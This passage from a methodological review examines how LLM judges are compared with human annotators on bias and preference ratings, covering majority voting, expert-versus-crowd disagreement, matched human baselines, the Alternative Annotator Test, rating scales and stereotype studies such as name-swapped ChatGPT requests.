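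Much of the improvement came from combining several facts about a person. An annotator's race alone left the error for individual ratings at 0.88, and their opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, also taken alone, lowered it only to 0.87. Combining both with the types of social media they used lowered it to 0.79. Orlikowski and colleagues, however, found no significant benefit from demographics, and *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) cites a later fine-tuned model that didn't benefit from them either.

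Better predictions don't show that the majority was wrong about a text. To conclude that, one must also argue that the target group's view should count for more, and its members may disagree with each other. Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group as a monolith, and say that predicted ratings are no substitute for recruiting more of its members.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, describes majority voting as one of the main places where demographic discrimination occurs, and says it typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. This can happen when one group dominates the pool and its views consistently differ from those of others. But the claim seems too strong as a general description. In most of the datasets that Hu and Collier examined, annotators' recorded traits explained only a small part of the variation in ratings, so many people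 who are outvoted will belong to the same demographic group as those in the majority.

### Experts, crowds and model rankings

An aggregated label also depends on where researchers recruit. In the study by Aroyo and colleagues, the safety experts and the crowd often disagreed, but perhaps only because they understood the questions differently. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, though it covers which of two answers people prefer rather than whether an answer is biased.

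The main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each comparison. Two people who disagree have no majority, and the two experts disagreed with each other half the time. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The crowdworkers' label still differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885, and in the remaining disagreements one group chose a winner while the other called a tie.

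A second dataset, MT-Bench, gave similar results. The benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparisons and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

Jha considers the 9.2% a minimum, because comparisons on which each pool is unanimous are probably easier than the rest. But it may not be a minimum, since the share of all 10,461 comparisons with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for handling split votes.

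Despite these disagreements, the six models ranked in the same order in both datasets whether Jha used expert or crowd labels, because most of the disagreements cancelled out. For example, if experts and the crowd disagree on ten of a model's 100 comparisons, and the crowd favours the model in six and its opponent in four, the model's win rate changes by only two points. In MultiPref, switching between expert and crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between -2.1 and +2.8 points.

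Whether such a change affects the ranking depends on how close the models are. Two of the six were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places, but didn't. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed places in 28% of the samples. Jha then estimated what would happen in larger rankings with the same range of win rates:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes place |
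|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

The estimate assumes that the models are evenly spaced and that their win rates change independently, and Jha could check the estimate for only six models. It also counts a swap between the 14th and 15th models as a change, so a ranking of 20 models could change and still be useful.

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models in conversations on topics of their own choice. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One of Mistral's models ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

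Some of this movement is probably noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. People of different ages may also have talked to the models about different things. Still, the result supports Jha's expectation that larger rankings depend on who rates. It may be weak evidence about rankings for bias, because when Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons.

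Jha also tested three LLM judges, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. They matched the crowd's label on 53.8%, 47.9% and 46.9% of the comparisons, but the experts' label on 46.9%, 42.7% and 43.2%, leaving gaps of 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. These figures exclude comparisons where a judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Including them shrinks the gaps to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two are no longer clearly different from zero.

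All three judges did at least agree more with crowdworkers than with experts. Jha suggests that companies may have trained the models on crowdworkers' preferences, but had no way to test this. If judges also agree more with crowdworkers about bias, a developer could make a judge look a few points better by validating it with crowdworkers instead of experts.

### When a ranking survives disagreement

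Results can also change when researchers draw different people from the same pool. Suppose five annotators vote 3 to 2 that a response is biased. If only three of them had rated it, the majority would have found it unbiased in three of the ten possible panels, whereas with a 4 to 1 vote, all ten panels would have found it biased.

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, repeatedly dropped some of the annotators to see how system rankings changed. On MT-Bench, where annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses, majority voting gave the least stable ranking of the three methods they compared. On a dataset of abusive conversations with 78.4% unanimity, all three methods gave the same ranking every time, though this is less reassuring because the dataset has only two systems to rank.

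Piot and colleagues asked whether a judge that disagrees with people about individual posts can still rank hate-speech classifiers correctly. They created artificial classifiers by randomly reversing a certain share of the human majority labels. They then scored each classifier against the human majority and against a judge's labels, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and -1 for the reverse order. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human majority, followed by its tau.

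| Dataset | Nemo | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETESTS (Spanish) | 0.31 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.93 | 0.04 / 0.89 |
| HateXplain (English) | 0.34 / 0.96 | 0.03 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.42 |
| Measuring Hate Speech (English) | 0.30 / 0.95 | 0.02 / 0.79 | -0.02 / -0.75 |

Llama's labels agreed with the human majority barely more than chance would predict, yet they ranked the classifiers in nearly the right order. This is in large part because the artificial classifiers differ only in how many random errors they contain. If a judge agrees with the majority even slightly more than chance would predict, each additional error tends to lower a classifier's score, and over thousands of posts this produces roughly the right order. On the last dataset, DeepSeek agreed with the majority slightly less than chance would predict, and its ranking was largely reversed.

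Real classifiers make systematic errors, and a judge may make the same ones. On HateXplain, the majority vote of the three judges missed 35.6% of the hateful posts about Jewish people but only 11.2% of those about women. The judges would overrate a classifier with the same weakness, and could rank it above one that detects antisemitism well. The human reference was also a majority vote of three people, so the test can't show whether the ranking would suit the annotators who were outvoted.

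To find out, researchers would need to rank the same systems separately with each annotator's or each group's ratings, which many datasets don't allow. Jha considered four preference datasets but could use only two, because one of the others had a single rater per conversation and the other contained only aggregated scores, with no record of who gave them. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for studies that use LLM judges, includes a question about whether researchers also present results without aggregation.

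## Why a judge can seem to beat human annotators

Researchers who keep the individual ratings can still compare them with a judge's in a misleading way. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots give different advice to users whose names suggest high or low social status in Chile. LLM judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how technical and how helpful they were. Five annotators scored 198 of the same answers, with three ratings per answer. On technicality, pairs of annotators had an average Pearson correlation of 0.34, while the judge's scores correlated at 0.57 with the annotators' mean. On helpfulness, the figures were 0.15 and 0.43.

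The study compared the judge with the average of three people's judgments, but compared each annotator with only one other person. An average is easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest this is the likely reason the judge seemed better than people.

Other researchers have also treated this kind of gap as evidence in the judge's favour. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge correlated at 0.715 with the mean of 16 experts, while the experts correlated at 0.158 with each other. The researchers concluded that the judge agrees with expert opinion more consistently than the experts agree with each other.

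### How much averaging helps

A simple model shows how large the effect is. Suppose each rating is the sum of a shared value, which reflects what all annotators see in the item, and an individual part, which covers that person's own standards, mood and mistakes. The individual parts are independent of each other and of the shared value, and have the same variance for every annotator.

Let each person's ratings have a variance of 1, and let any two people's ratings correlate at r. The shared value is all they have in common, so its variance must be r, which leaves 1 - r for the individual part. Averaging k people keeps the shared value intact but divides the variance of the individual part by k. The variance of the average is therefore

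r + (1 - r)/k = (1 + (k - 1)r)/k

Now add one more annotator, no better or worse than the others. This person's covariance with the average is r, again because only the shared value connects them. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

r × √(k / (1 + (k - 1)r))

With r = 0.25 and k = 5, the square root is √2.5, or about 1.58, so an annotator who correlates at 0.25 with other individuals correlates at 0.40 with their average. A judge that correlated at 0.40 with the average would be as good as one extra annotator, but it would seem far better to anyone who compared its 0.40 with the annotators' 0.25.

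The fair comparison uses a matched human baseline, which compares each annotator in turn with the average of the others. With five annotators, one person scores 0.38 against the mean of the other four. This is slightly below 0.40 because averaging four ratings cancels out a little less noise than averaging five.

Researchers have to leave the annotator's own rating out of the average. Otherwise, the annotator would partly be matching their own rating and would score 0.63, which would be unfair to the judge.

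| Who is rating | Against one annotator | Against the mean of five others |
|---|---|---|
| An extra annotator | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| A judge that knows the shared value exactly | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Even the perfect judge in the second row reaches only 0.50 against a single person, because the shared value does not predict that person's individual part.

In this model, averaging multiplies every score by the same factor, so it is easy to check how much of a reported gap it explains. With the three ratings per answer that Abeliuk and colleagues used, an extra annotator would score about 0.46 on technicality and 0.23 on helpfulness, so averaging accounts for about half of the judge's lead on technicality and a quarter of it on helpfulness. The judge may really have tracked the shared value more closely than a typical annotator did. But for each quality, the researchers reported the judge model that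 correlated best with these same annotators, which favours the judge.

For the 16 experts, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.34 for an extra expert, still well below the judge's 0.715. But the model fits these data less well. Some pairs of experts correlated as highly as 0.88, which is unlikely if all the experts were equally noisy, and nearly all the scores were close to the top of the scale. Comparing each expert with the mean of the other 15 would be a better test than the formula.

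Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the highest correlation that any predictor can reach with average ratings, without assuming that people disagree equally about every item. This ceiling is the square root of the share of the variance in the averages that isn't noise. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives an equivalent formula. In the worked example, the ceiling is √(0.25/0.40), or about 0.79, as in the table.

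The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between the averages of two separate but similar panels. Cumlin checked this by splitting four sets of speech, film and music ratings in half, and the predicted and actual correlations differed by less than 0.04. Under the simple model, the ceiling for the technicality scores is about 0.78, so the judge's 0.57 is closer to the best possible result than it seems.

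### What matched comparisons have found

A judge can still beat individual annotators in a fair comparison. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) correlated each of 36 participants' judgments with the mean of the others'. A GPT-5 judge did better than 29 of them, and predicted the group's mean about as well as the average of two people would. Averaging several LLM judges helped much less than averaging several people, possibly because different models make similar errors.

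Another fair option is to compare judges with individual annotators rather than with an average. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) did this on 1,994 items, using Cohen's kappa. Agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.801, and 27 of 54 judges earned the top grade by scoring close to that or above it.

Judges did far worse on chatbot safety, which is closer to bias. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 20 datasets, including the 350 conversations that Aroyo and colleagues had a large crowd rate for safety. One rater's kappa with the crowd's aggregated label was 0.32. The six judges that answered most reliably across the datasets scored between -0.22 and -0.02, so all did worse than chance. The researchers used random labels where models refused to answer, but that would pull kappa towards zero, not below it. These were 2024 models, and newer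 ones may do better.

A matched baseline also depends on which people provide it, because the "shared value" in the model is whatever one panel has in common, and another panel may share something else. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had a Qwen model score 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' mean and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers' mean, averaged over four qualities, including coherence and relevance.

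Each crowdworker correlated at about 0.62 with the mean of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. The experts' mean predicted the crowdworkers no better than the judge did, so the judge wasn't unusually bad at it. Correcting for noise would not address the problem. Both panels were internally consistent, so their ceilings are high, and dividing the judge's 0.04 by a ceiling of about 0.9 still gives about 0.04. Narayanan concludes that an agreement figure means little without the name of the panel.

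The experts' baseline in this study, 0.76, is probably too high. They rated in two rounds and, unlike the judge, could see the other experts' first scores in the second, so their ratings were no longer independent.

### Why disputed items flatter a judge

A judge can also look good for reasons other than averaging. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a judge's overall agreement holds both where people agree and where they don't. In one of its tests, on natural language inference, five people labeled each item and the judge was Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for items grouped by level of human agreement.

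| Annotators who chose the most common label | Share of items | Annotators with each other | Judge with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All items together | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Over all items, the judge seems to match human annotators. When the items are split by whether the annotators agree, the judge appears to beat them by a wide margin on disputed items and to fall short on unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues argue that the disputed items make the overall match misleading, since a judge that really approximated the majority would also do so on the unanimous ones.

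On disputed items, even a coin toss can agree with human annotators more than they agree with each other. If two annotators give opposite answers on whether a response is biased, their agreement on that response is zero. A coin toss matches exactly one of them, so its average agreement with the two is 50%. Elangovan and colleagues simulated this with random labels and found that the random labeller could appear to do better than people when enough items were disputed. Its weakness became obvious only as the share of undisputed items grew.

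The coin scores higher because of how the items were chosen. Selecting items on which the annotators disagreed guarantees that their agreement will be low, even if some of the disagreements were slips. The selection didn't use the judge's labels, so it doesn't force the judge's agreement down. The reverse happens on unanimous items, where the annotators' alpha is 1.00 by construction. A sixth annotator would probably not have matched all five every time either, so the 0.83 in the first row overstates how far the judge falls short of a person.

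The choice of human reference also affected which judge looked best. On summaries whose relevance people disputed, Mistral Large had the highest Spearman correlation with the annotators' median (0.42, against 0.36 for Sonnet). When the reference was a single annotator, Sonnet had the highest correlation (0.22, against 0.19 for Mistral Large).

For ratings that depend on perception, Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure that needs no single correct score. They group items into bins by the annotators' median rating, so all items with a median of 4, for example, share a bin. Within each bin, they compare the distribution of all human ratings with that of the judge's ratings, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. They average the results, weighting each bin by its number of items.

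Looking at ratings this way can reveal habits that don't show up in a single agreement score. When Mistral Large rated summaries for coherence, its alpha with the annotators' median was 0.49. It never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the annotators' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. The measure can miss errors too, because a judge can match the distribution in a bin while giving the high scores to the wrong items. Its inventors therefore recommend reporting it alongside agreement on the items that people found clear.

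### Separating the two effects

Splitting items by disagreement doesn't remove the advantage of being compared with an average, because the judge in the table was still scored against a majority label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two effects by testing whether a judge still looks better than a person when both are scored the same way. All its data are ratings of software, so they don't directly measure how well judges detect bias, but the same statistical problems would affect ratings of bias.

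They reanalysed three datasets, each with the judge that had done best in the original study:

- For 1,163 short summaries of computer code, three people per summary rated how adequate, concise and fluent it was. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
- For 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change, six people rated how well the message explained what had changed and why. The judge was GPT-4.
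- For 124 pieces of Java code, nine students rated readability. The judge was Mistral Large.

They measured the gap between people and the judge in three ways. Writing A for Krippendorff's alpha, the gaps are:

raw gap = A(all annotators) - A(judge, median)

matched gap = A(one annotator, median of the others) - A(judge, median)

pairwise gap = average A(annotator, annotator) - average A(judge, annotator)

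A positive gap means that people do better than the judge. The raw gap is the usual unfair comparison, in which the judge is compared with a median but annotators are compared with individuals. The matched gap compares each annotator in turn with a median too, and the pairwise gap compares the judge with individuals.

| What people rated | Annotators with each other | One annotator with the others' median | Judge with the median |
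|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, all code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Why a change was made, all messages | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Why a change was made, contested messages | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| What changed, all messages | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Adequacy, all Python summaries | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Adequacy, contested Python summaries | -0.02 | -0.02 | 0.41 |

On readability and on explaining why a change was made, the judge scores above the annotators' agreement with each other but below the matched baseline. Across all items, people were ahead on the matched gap in all nine comparisons, though their leads on those two were small enough to be chance. They were also ahead on every pairwise gap, and only their lead on readability could easily be chance.

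The judge sometimes stayed ahead on contested items, where the annotators disagreed most. For the 200 contested messages about why a change was made, GPT-4's lead shrank from 0.24 to 0.06 with a matched baseline and was no longer statistically significant. For the adequacy of contested code summaries, matching made almost no difference. There were only three annotators, so the "median of the others" was the median of two people, and the summaries counted as contested because all three gave different scores.

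For example, suppose three annotators rate a summary 1, 3 and 5, and each is compared with the median of the other two. The one who gave a 1 is compared with a 4, and the one who gave a 5 with a 2, so both are three points off. A judge that gives a 3 matches the full panel's median exactly. It beats two of the annotators by giving a middle score, even if it interpreted the summary no better than any of the three.

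To find out how much of the lead came from this kind of selection, He and colleagues scored one of the three annotators as if that person were the judge, using only the other two to decide which summaries were contested. On adequacy, this person led the other two by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python summaries. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same two people, led by only 0.26 and 0.30, so its lead is not evidence that it judges better than a human annotator.

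The commit messages had six annotators, so three could decide which messages were contested while the other three provided the ratings for the comparison. Over all 20 ways of choosing the first three, GPT-4's average lead on the contested messages was 0.03. Another check used five annotators both to select the messages and to provide the median, then compared GPT-4 and the sixth annotator with that median. The sixth annotator led by 0.04, a difference small enough to be chance.

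GPT-4 kept a statistically significant lead of 0.07 on the pairwise gap for these messages. But the same six people had determined which messages were contested, so selection lowered their agreement in this comparison too.

The last check also shows that selecting messages on which annotators agree can make a judge look worse by comparison. When five annotators agreed completely about a message, the sixth didn't always match them. Alpha was 0.93 for what had changed and 0.76 for why, whereas a unanimous panel scores 1.00 by construction. GPT-4 still scored significantly lower than the sixth annotator, so it did fall short on clear messages, but by less than it had first appeared.

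### Newer models and a single score

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two methods that combine several ratings from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. None of them consistently improved on the older judges. Over all items, each agreed with the median more closely than the original judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons.

On the contested messages about why a change was made, the three newer models scored between 0.50 and 0.56. These scores are higher than the 0.40 the annotators scored with each other, but none exceeded the matched baseline of 0.57. On readability, the newer models scored between 0.17 and 0.19, well below both the matched baseline of 0.40 and the older Mistral Large's 0.28.

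The two combined methods did much better on readability, at 0.52 and 0.46. In a follow-up check, one of them, CodeVisionary, did significantly better than a held-out annotator. So a judge can beat a fair baseline on some tasks, even in this study. The researchers reused the original studies' prompts word for word, and prompts written for the newer models might have given better results.

For people who need one number, they propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. It compares a judge's average distance from individual ratings with two reference points: random scores, which count as 0, and the annotators' distance from each other, which counts as 1. For each item, let R be the average distance of random scores from the human ratings, J the judge's distance and H the annotators' distance from each other. The score is

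sum of w × (R - J) / sum of w × (R - H)

The weight w is R - H, or zero if that is negative, so an item counts for more when people agree about it much better than random scores would. If R is 2, H is 0 and J is 1 on one item, the judge is halfway between random scoring and human agreement, so its score is 0.5.

GPT-4 scored 0.87 on explaining why a change was made. Contested messages made up half of the dataset but received 17% of the weight in that score. This weighting seems reasonable if disagreement is mostly noise. For bias, however, the contested outputs may be the ones that matter most, and they would have little effect on the score. He and colleagues recommend reporting the score together with separate results for clear and contested items.

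### The Alternative Annotator Test

A developer may want to know whether the judge can replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes or no answer. The test needs at least three annotators and a random sample of about 50 to 100 items.

1. Take one annotator out. For each item, measure how well the judge matches the remaining annotators, and how well the absent annotator matches them. With labels, this is the share of the others who chose the same label. With scores, it is based on the distance from the others' scores.
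2. Count the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the absent annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε. The margin is an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests, so that on average at most 5% of the judge's "wins" are false.
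5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators against whom the judge won. The judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

Because of the margin, a judge can pass without being better than the annotators. With ε at 0.2 and enough items, a judge that did at least as well as an annotator on 70% of items would win even if the annotator did at least as well as the judge on 80%, because the judge only has to exceed 60% (80% minus 20 points).

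The test compares the judge and the annotator against the same people, so it avoids the mismatch between individuals and averages. But it rewards a judge for agreeing with the majority. Suppose three of five annotators call a pair of responses biased, two don't, and the judge labels it biased. If one of the two dissenters is left out, the judge matches three of the remaining four people and the dissenter matches one, so the judge wins. If one of the three is left out, the judge and that person gave the same answer, so they tie. A judge that always agreed with the majority would never score below an annotator on any item, even if it consistently disagreed with one of them. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for subjective tasks that takes minority opinions into account.

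At least one combination of model and prompting method passed the standard test on nine of ten datasets. With six models and four prompting methods, there were up to 24 combinations to choose from. The result shows that a suitable judge often exists, but a researcher who picks one combination in advance is less likely to get one that passes.

The test also needs many ratings from each annotator. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, far too few to test each person separately. *STATe-of-Thoughts* instead reported the average advantage probability, the share of cases in which the judge did at least as well as the left-out annotator. Ties also count for the judge in this measure, so a value well above 0.5 doesn't prove that the judge was better.

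*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for datasets like this. It repeatedly resamples the items and draws at least three human ratings for each. It then replaces one rating per item with the judge's and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, can rise by up to 10%. If people's alpha is 0.24, the new alpha can be as low as about 0.16. The judge passes if at least 95% of the resamples stay within the limit.

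Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 passed the test, and 95 passed when each judge used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where the human annotators' alpha is at least 0.2, because below that there may be too little shared opinion to preserve. They also warn that a judge can pass without matching a smaller group of annotators. If the ratings include each annotator's group, they suggest testing each group separately.

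### The rating scale

All these comparisons can change with the rating scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0-5, 0-10 and 0-100. The items came from six benchmarks, including one on toxicity and one on moral choices. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's r, falls when a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low.

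| Scale | Students' mean with models' mean | Reliability of the students' mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0-5 | 0.853 | 0.957 |
| 0-10 | 0.805 | 0.941 |
| 0-100 | 0.840 | 0.953 |

These values are high partly because the human and model scores are both averages. By the standard formula, a reliability of 0.957 for the mean of 12 students corresponds to about 0.65 for one student. The best single model, GPT-4o, reached 0.816 on the 0-5 scale, compared with 0.853 for the mean of the six models.

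Overall agreement was highest on the 0-5 scale, but this is only modest evidence that the scale is better in general. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, and the best scale differed between benchmarks, so Li and colleagues call for checking each task separately. For toxicity, agreement was 0.862 on the 0-5 scale and 0.832 on the 0-10 scale. For open-ended chatbot answers, agreement was highest on the 0-10 scale, at 0.570, compared with 0.517 on the 0-5 scale.

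Some of the drop in agreement on the 0-10 scale may have come from the students rather than the models. The six men agreed with each other less on that scale than on 0-5 (0.836 against 0.904), and their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751. The women were almost equally consistent on both scales, and their agreement with the models fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. Noisier ratings are harder for any judge to match, so a change of scale can make a judge look worse even if its ratings are just as good.

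## How closely judges match people on stereotypes and unequal treatment

Studies of stereotypes and unequal treatment usually compare a judge with a majority label or a mean rating, which is easier to match than one person's ratings. The results can show whether a judge agrees with a group's overall opinion, but rarely whether it could replace a member of the group.

### Name-swapped chats

Eloundou and colleagues ran one of the first large studies of unequal treatment in everyday chatbot use, swapping the user's name in 1.1 million requests to ChatGPT. For the comparison with people, they used public chat logs to protect users' privacy. The 454 crowd workers gave 40 ratings per pair, split evenly between the two groups compared.

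The table shows how the judge's scores correlated with people's mean ratings. The last column gives the share of pairs on which the judge's score and the mean rating pointed in the same direction. The ranges are rough 95% intervals, calculated from the correlation and the number of pairs.

| Names compared | Pairs | Correlation | Likely range | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 52 | 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.92 | 90% |
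| Asian and white | about 50 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.85 | 68% |
| Black and white | about 50 | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.80 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 43 | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.58 | 42% |

For gender, the judge closely tracked the average opinion of both female and male raters. For the Hispanic-white pairs, it matched the direction of people's ratings less than half the time, although with 43 pairs the difference from 50% could easily be due to chance.

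These correlations are easier to reach because the researchers reversed the order of the answers in about half the pairs, which turns a score of 0.9 into -0.9. Suppose the judge had scored every pair 1 while people averaged 0.3. After the reversals, the judge's scores would be 1 and -1, and people's would be 0.3 and -0.3. The two sets would correlate perfectly, even though most people saw no harmful stereotype in any pair. So the correlation depends heavily on whether people and the judge agree on which answer fits which group, and much less on whether they agree about the harm. For gender, the two sets of ratings were also similar in size, so the correlation of 0.86 reflects more than agreement on direction.

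Even so, people's mean rating was below the judge's score in all six gender examples that the researchers published. This is partly because a mean of 40 ratings reaches 1 only if all 40 people see a stereotype, while a single model can give a score of 1 on its own.

The judge and people differed most on an example in which a user asked the chatbot to "say something bad" while bragging about their accomplishments. The answer to a user named Lisa was modest and mentioned room for improvement, while the answer to a user named Andrew boasted about having "set a pretty high bar". The judge scored the pair 0.96 for harmful stereotyping, close to certainty, while people's mean score was 0.07.

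The study reports only means, so we can't tell how individual raters saw this pair. With 40 raters, a mean of 0.07 could come from three who saw a stereotype and 37 who saw none, or from 20 who saw a stereotype, 17 who saw the reverse and three who saw neither. The judge would agree with only three raters in the first case, but with half of them in the second.

### Stereotype or harm?

The three largest disagreements on the Hispanic-white pairs all involved requests about language or being understood. In one, a user asked which languages the chatbot speaks. Rocio got a long list that included Spanish, and Jenna was told only about English. The judge scored this 0.97 as a harmful stereotype, presumably because the longer answer assumes that a user with a Hispanic name wants another language. People averaged -0.20, so about eight more raters chose the reverse than agreed with the judge. The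 raters who chose the reverse may have thought it would be worse to give the English-only answer to the Hispanic user.

Raters were asked about a "harmful stereotype", but in these pairs the stereotypical answer is arguably the more helpful one. A rater who focuses on the stereotype and one who focuses on the harm can reasonably choose opposite options. If raters did this, some of the low agreement comes from the question rather than from the judge.

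### Other judges on the same pairs

The researchers also tried judges from two other companies, and the table gives these judges' correlations with people's means. All of them were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

| Judge | Gender | Asian-white | Black-white | Hispanic-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
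| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.39 | -0.09 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other model families do not agree substantially better with people than GPT-4o does. This is true for gender, but on the Hispanic-white pairs the two larger Llama models did about twice as well as GPT-4o, whose correlation with human ratings was only 0.34. The researchers had wondered whether that low figure came from a shortage of biased pairs or from a weak judge. Since the Llama models rated the same pairs, the judge is probably at least part of the problem. A correlation of 0.86 on gender did not ensure a similar one for another group, even with the same instructions.

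GPT-4o also did poorly on some simpler questions. To find milder forms of unequal treatment, the researchers asked it which of two answers used simpler language, and 50 people rated each pair. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs was 0.48. In one case, a user asked for the date 40 days before a concert. One answer gave the date in two sentences, and the other worked through the calculation. GPT-4o rated the longer answer as almost certainly simpler, but at least 41 of the 50 people chose the short one. Because the raters barely disagreed, this looks like a mistake by GPT-4o rather than a different standard. The researchers treat their findings on these milder differences as a proof of concept.

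### Questions designed to provoke bias

Harmful stereotypes are rare in ordinary chats, so Staab and colleagues built a benchmark, CAB, from questions designed to produce them. An algorithm repeatedly rewrote questions and kept those that drew the most biased answers. The researchers then removed poor questions by hand, leaving 407. GPT-5-mini wrote the questions and also served as the judge.

The human study kept 47 of its 75 recruits, who rated 352 questions about sex, race and religion. The judge had given two-thirds of these questions at least 3 out of 5, but had given only three questions a 5.

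On the 259 questions with more than one rating, the mean standard deviation was 0.8 on the five-point scale. Staab and colleagues took this as a sign that people find it hard to score bias consistently. They also found that a histogram of the differences between pairs of people looked similar to one of the differences between a person and the judge, and concluded that the judge behaves like an average human rater.

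This comparison has an advantage over most others in this field because it measures the judge against individuals rather than their average. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because similar histograms show only that the judge differs from a person about as much as another person does, and that difference could be large. If everyone, including the judge, picked scores at random, using each score equally often, the two histograms would match perfectly even though nobody had detected any bias.

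The standard deviation of 0.8 isn't enough to tell how much the annotators disagreed. If two people rated a question, their scores were either 1.1 or 1.6 points apart, depending on which of two common formulas the researchers used. Two people choosing at random from 1 to 5 would be 1.6 points apart on average. A chance-corrected measure such as alpha would show how much more the annotators agreed than if they had guessed, but the human study doesn't report one. It also doesn't report a correlation between the annotators' scores and the judge's.

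People's mean score tended to rise with the judge's score, although people's scores covered a narrower range. This second result does suggest that people and the judge were responding to the same thing.

Staab and colleagues attribute the narrower range partly to the summaries that people read in place of the full answers. The summaries could have made differences easier or harder to notice. The model that wrote them was asked for "detectable differences" and told to leave out generic encouragement, so a small difference that might go unnoticed in several pages would stand out in a short list. But tone is hard to convey in bullet points, and differences in tone are among the most common biases found with the benchmark, so people may have missed some of what the judge scored highly.

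People's scores would have covered a somewhat narrower range than the judge's even if everyone had read the same text. The researchers grouped questions by the judge's score, which contains some error. The highest-scoring group will therefore include some questions the judge overrated, and the lowest-scoring group some it underrated. A second, equally good rater would on average score both groups closer to the middle, so the narrower range doesn't prove that people are more cautious than the judge.

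The wording of the task matters more. The first question for participants was whether the answers differed significantly between groups, "regardless of whether that difference is ultimately justified". Separate questions covered justification and whether the answers openly discussed the bias, but the published comparison uses only the first score. Two people who disagree about whether equal thirds for the female co-founder are unfair could still agree that the two emails differ. The study therefore tests mainly whether the judge detects differences, and less whether its ratings of which ones are wrong match people's. CAB's overall score also depends on the judge's ratings for justification and acknowledgment, so errors there could change how models rank.

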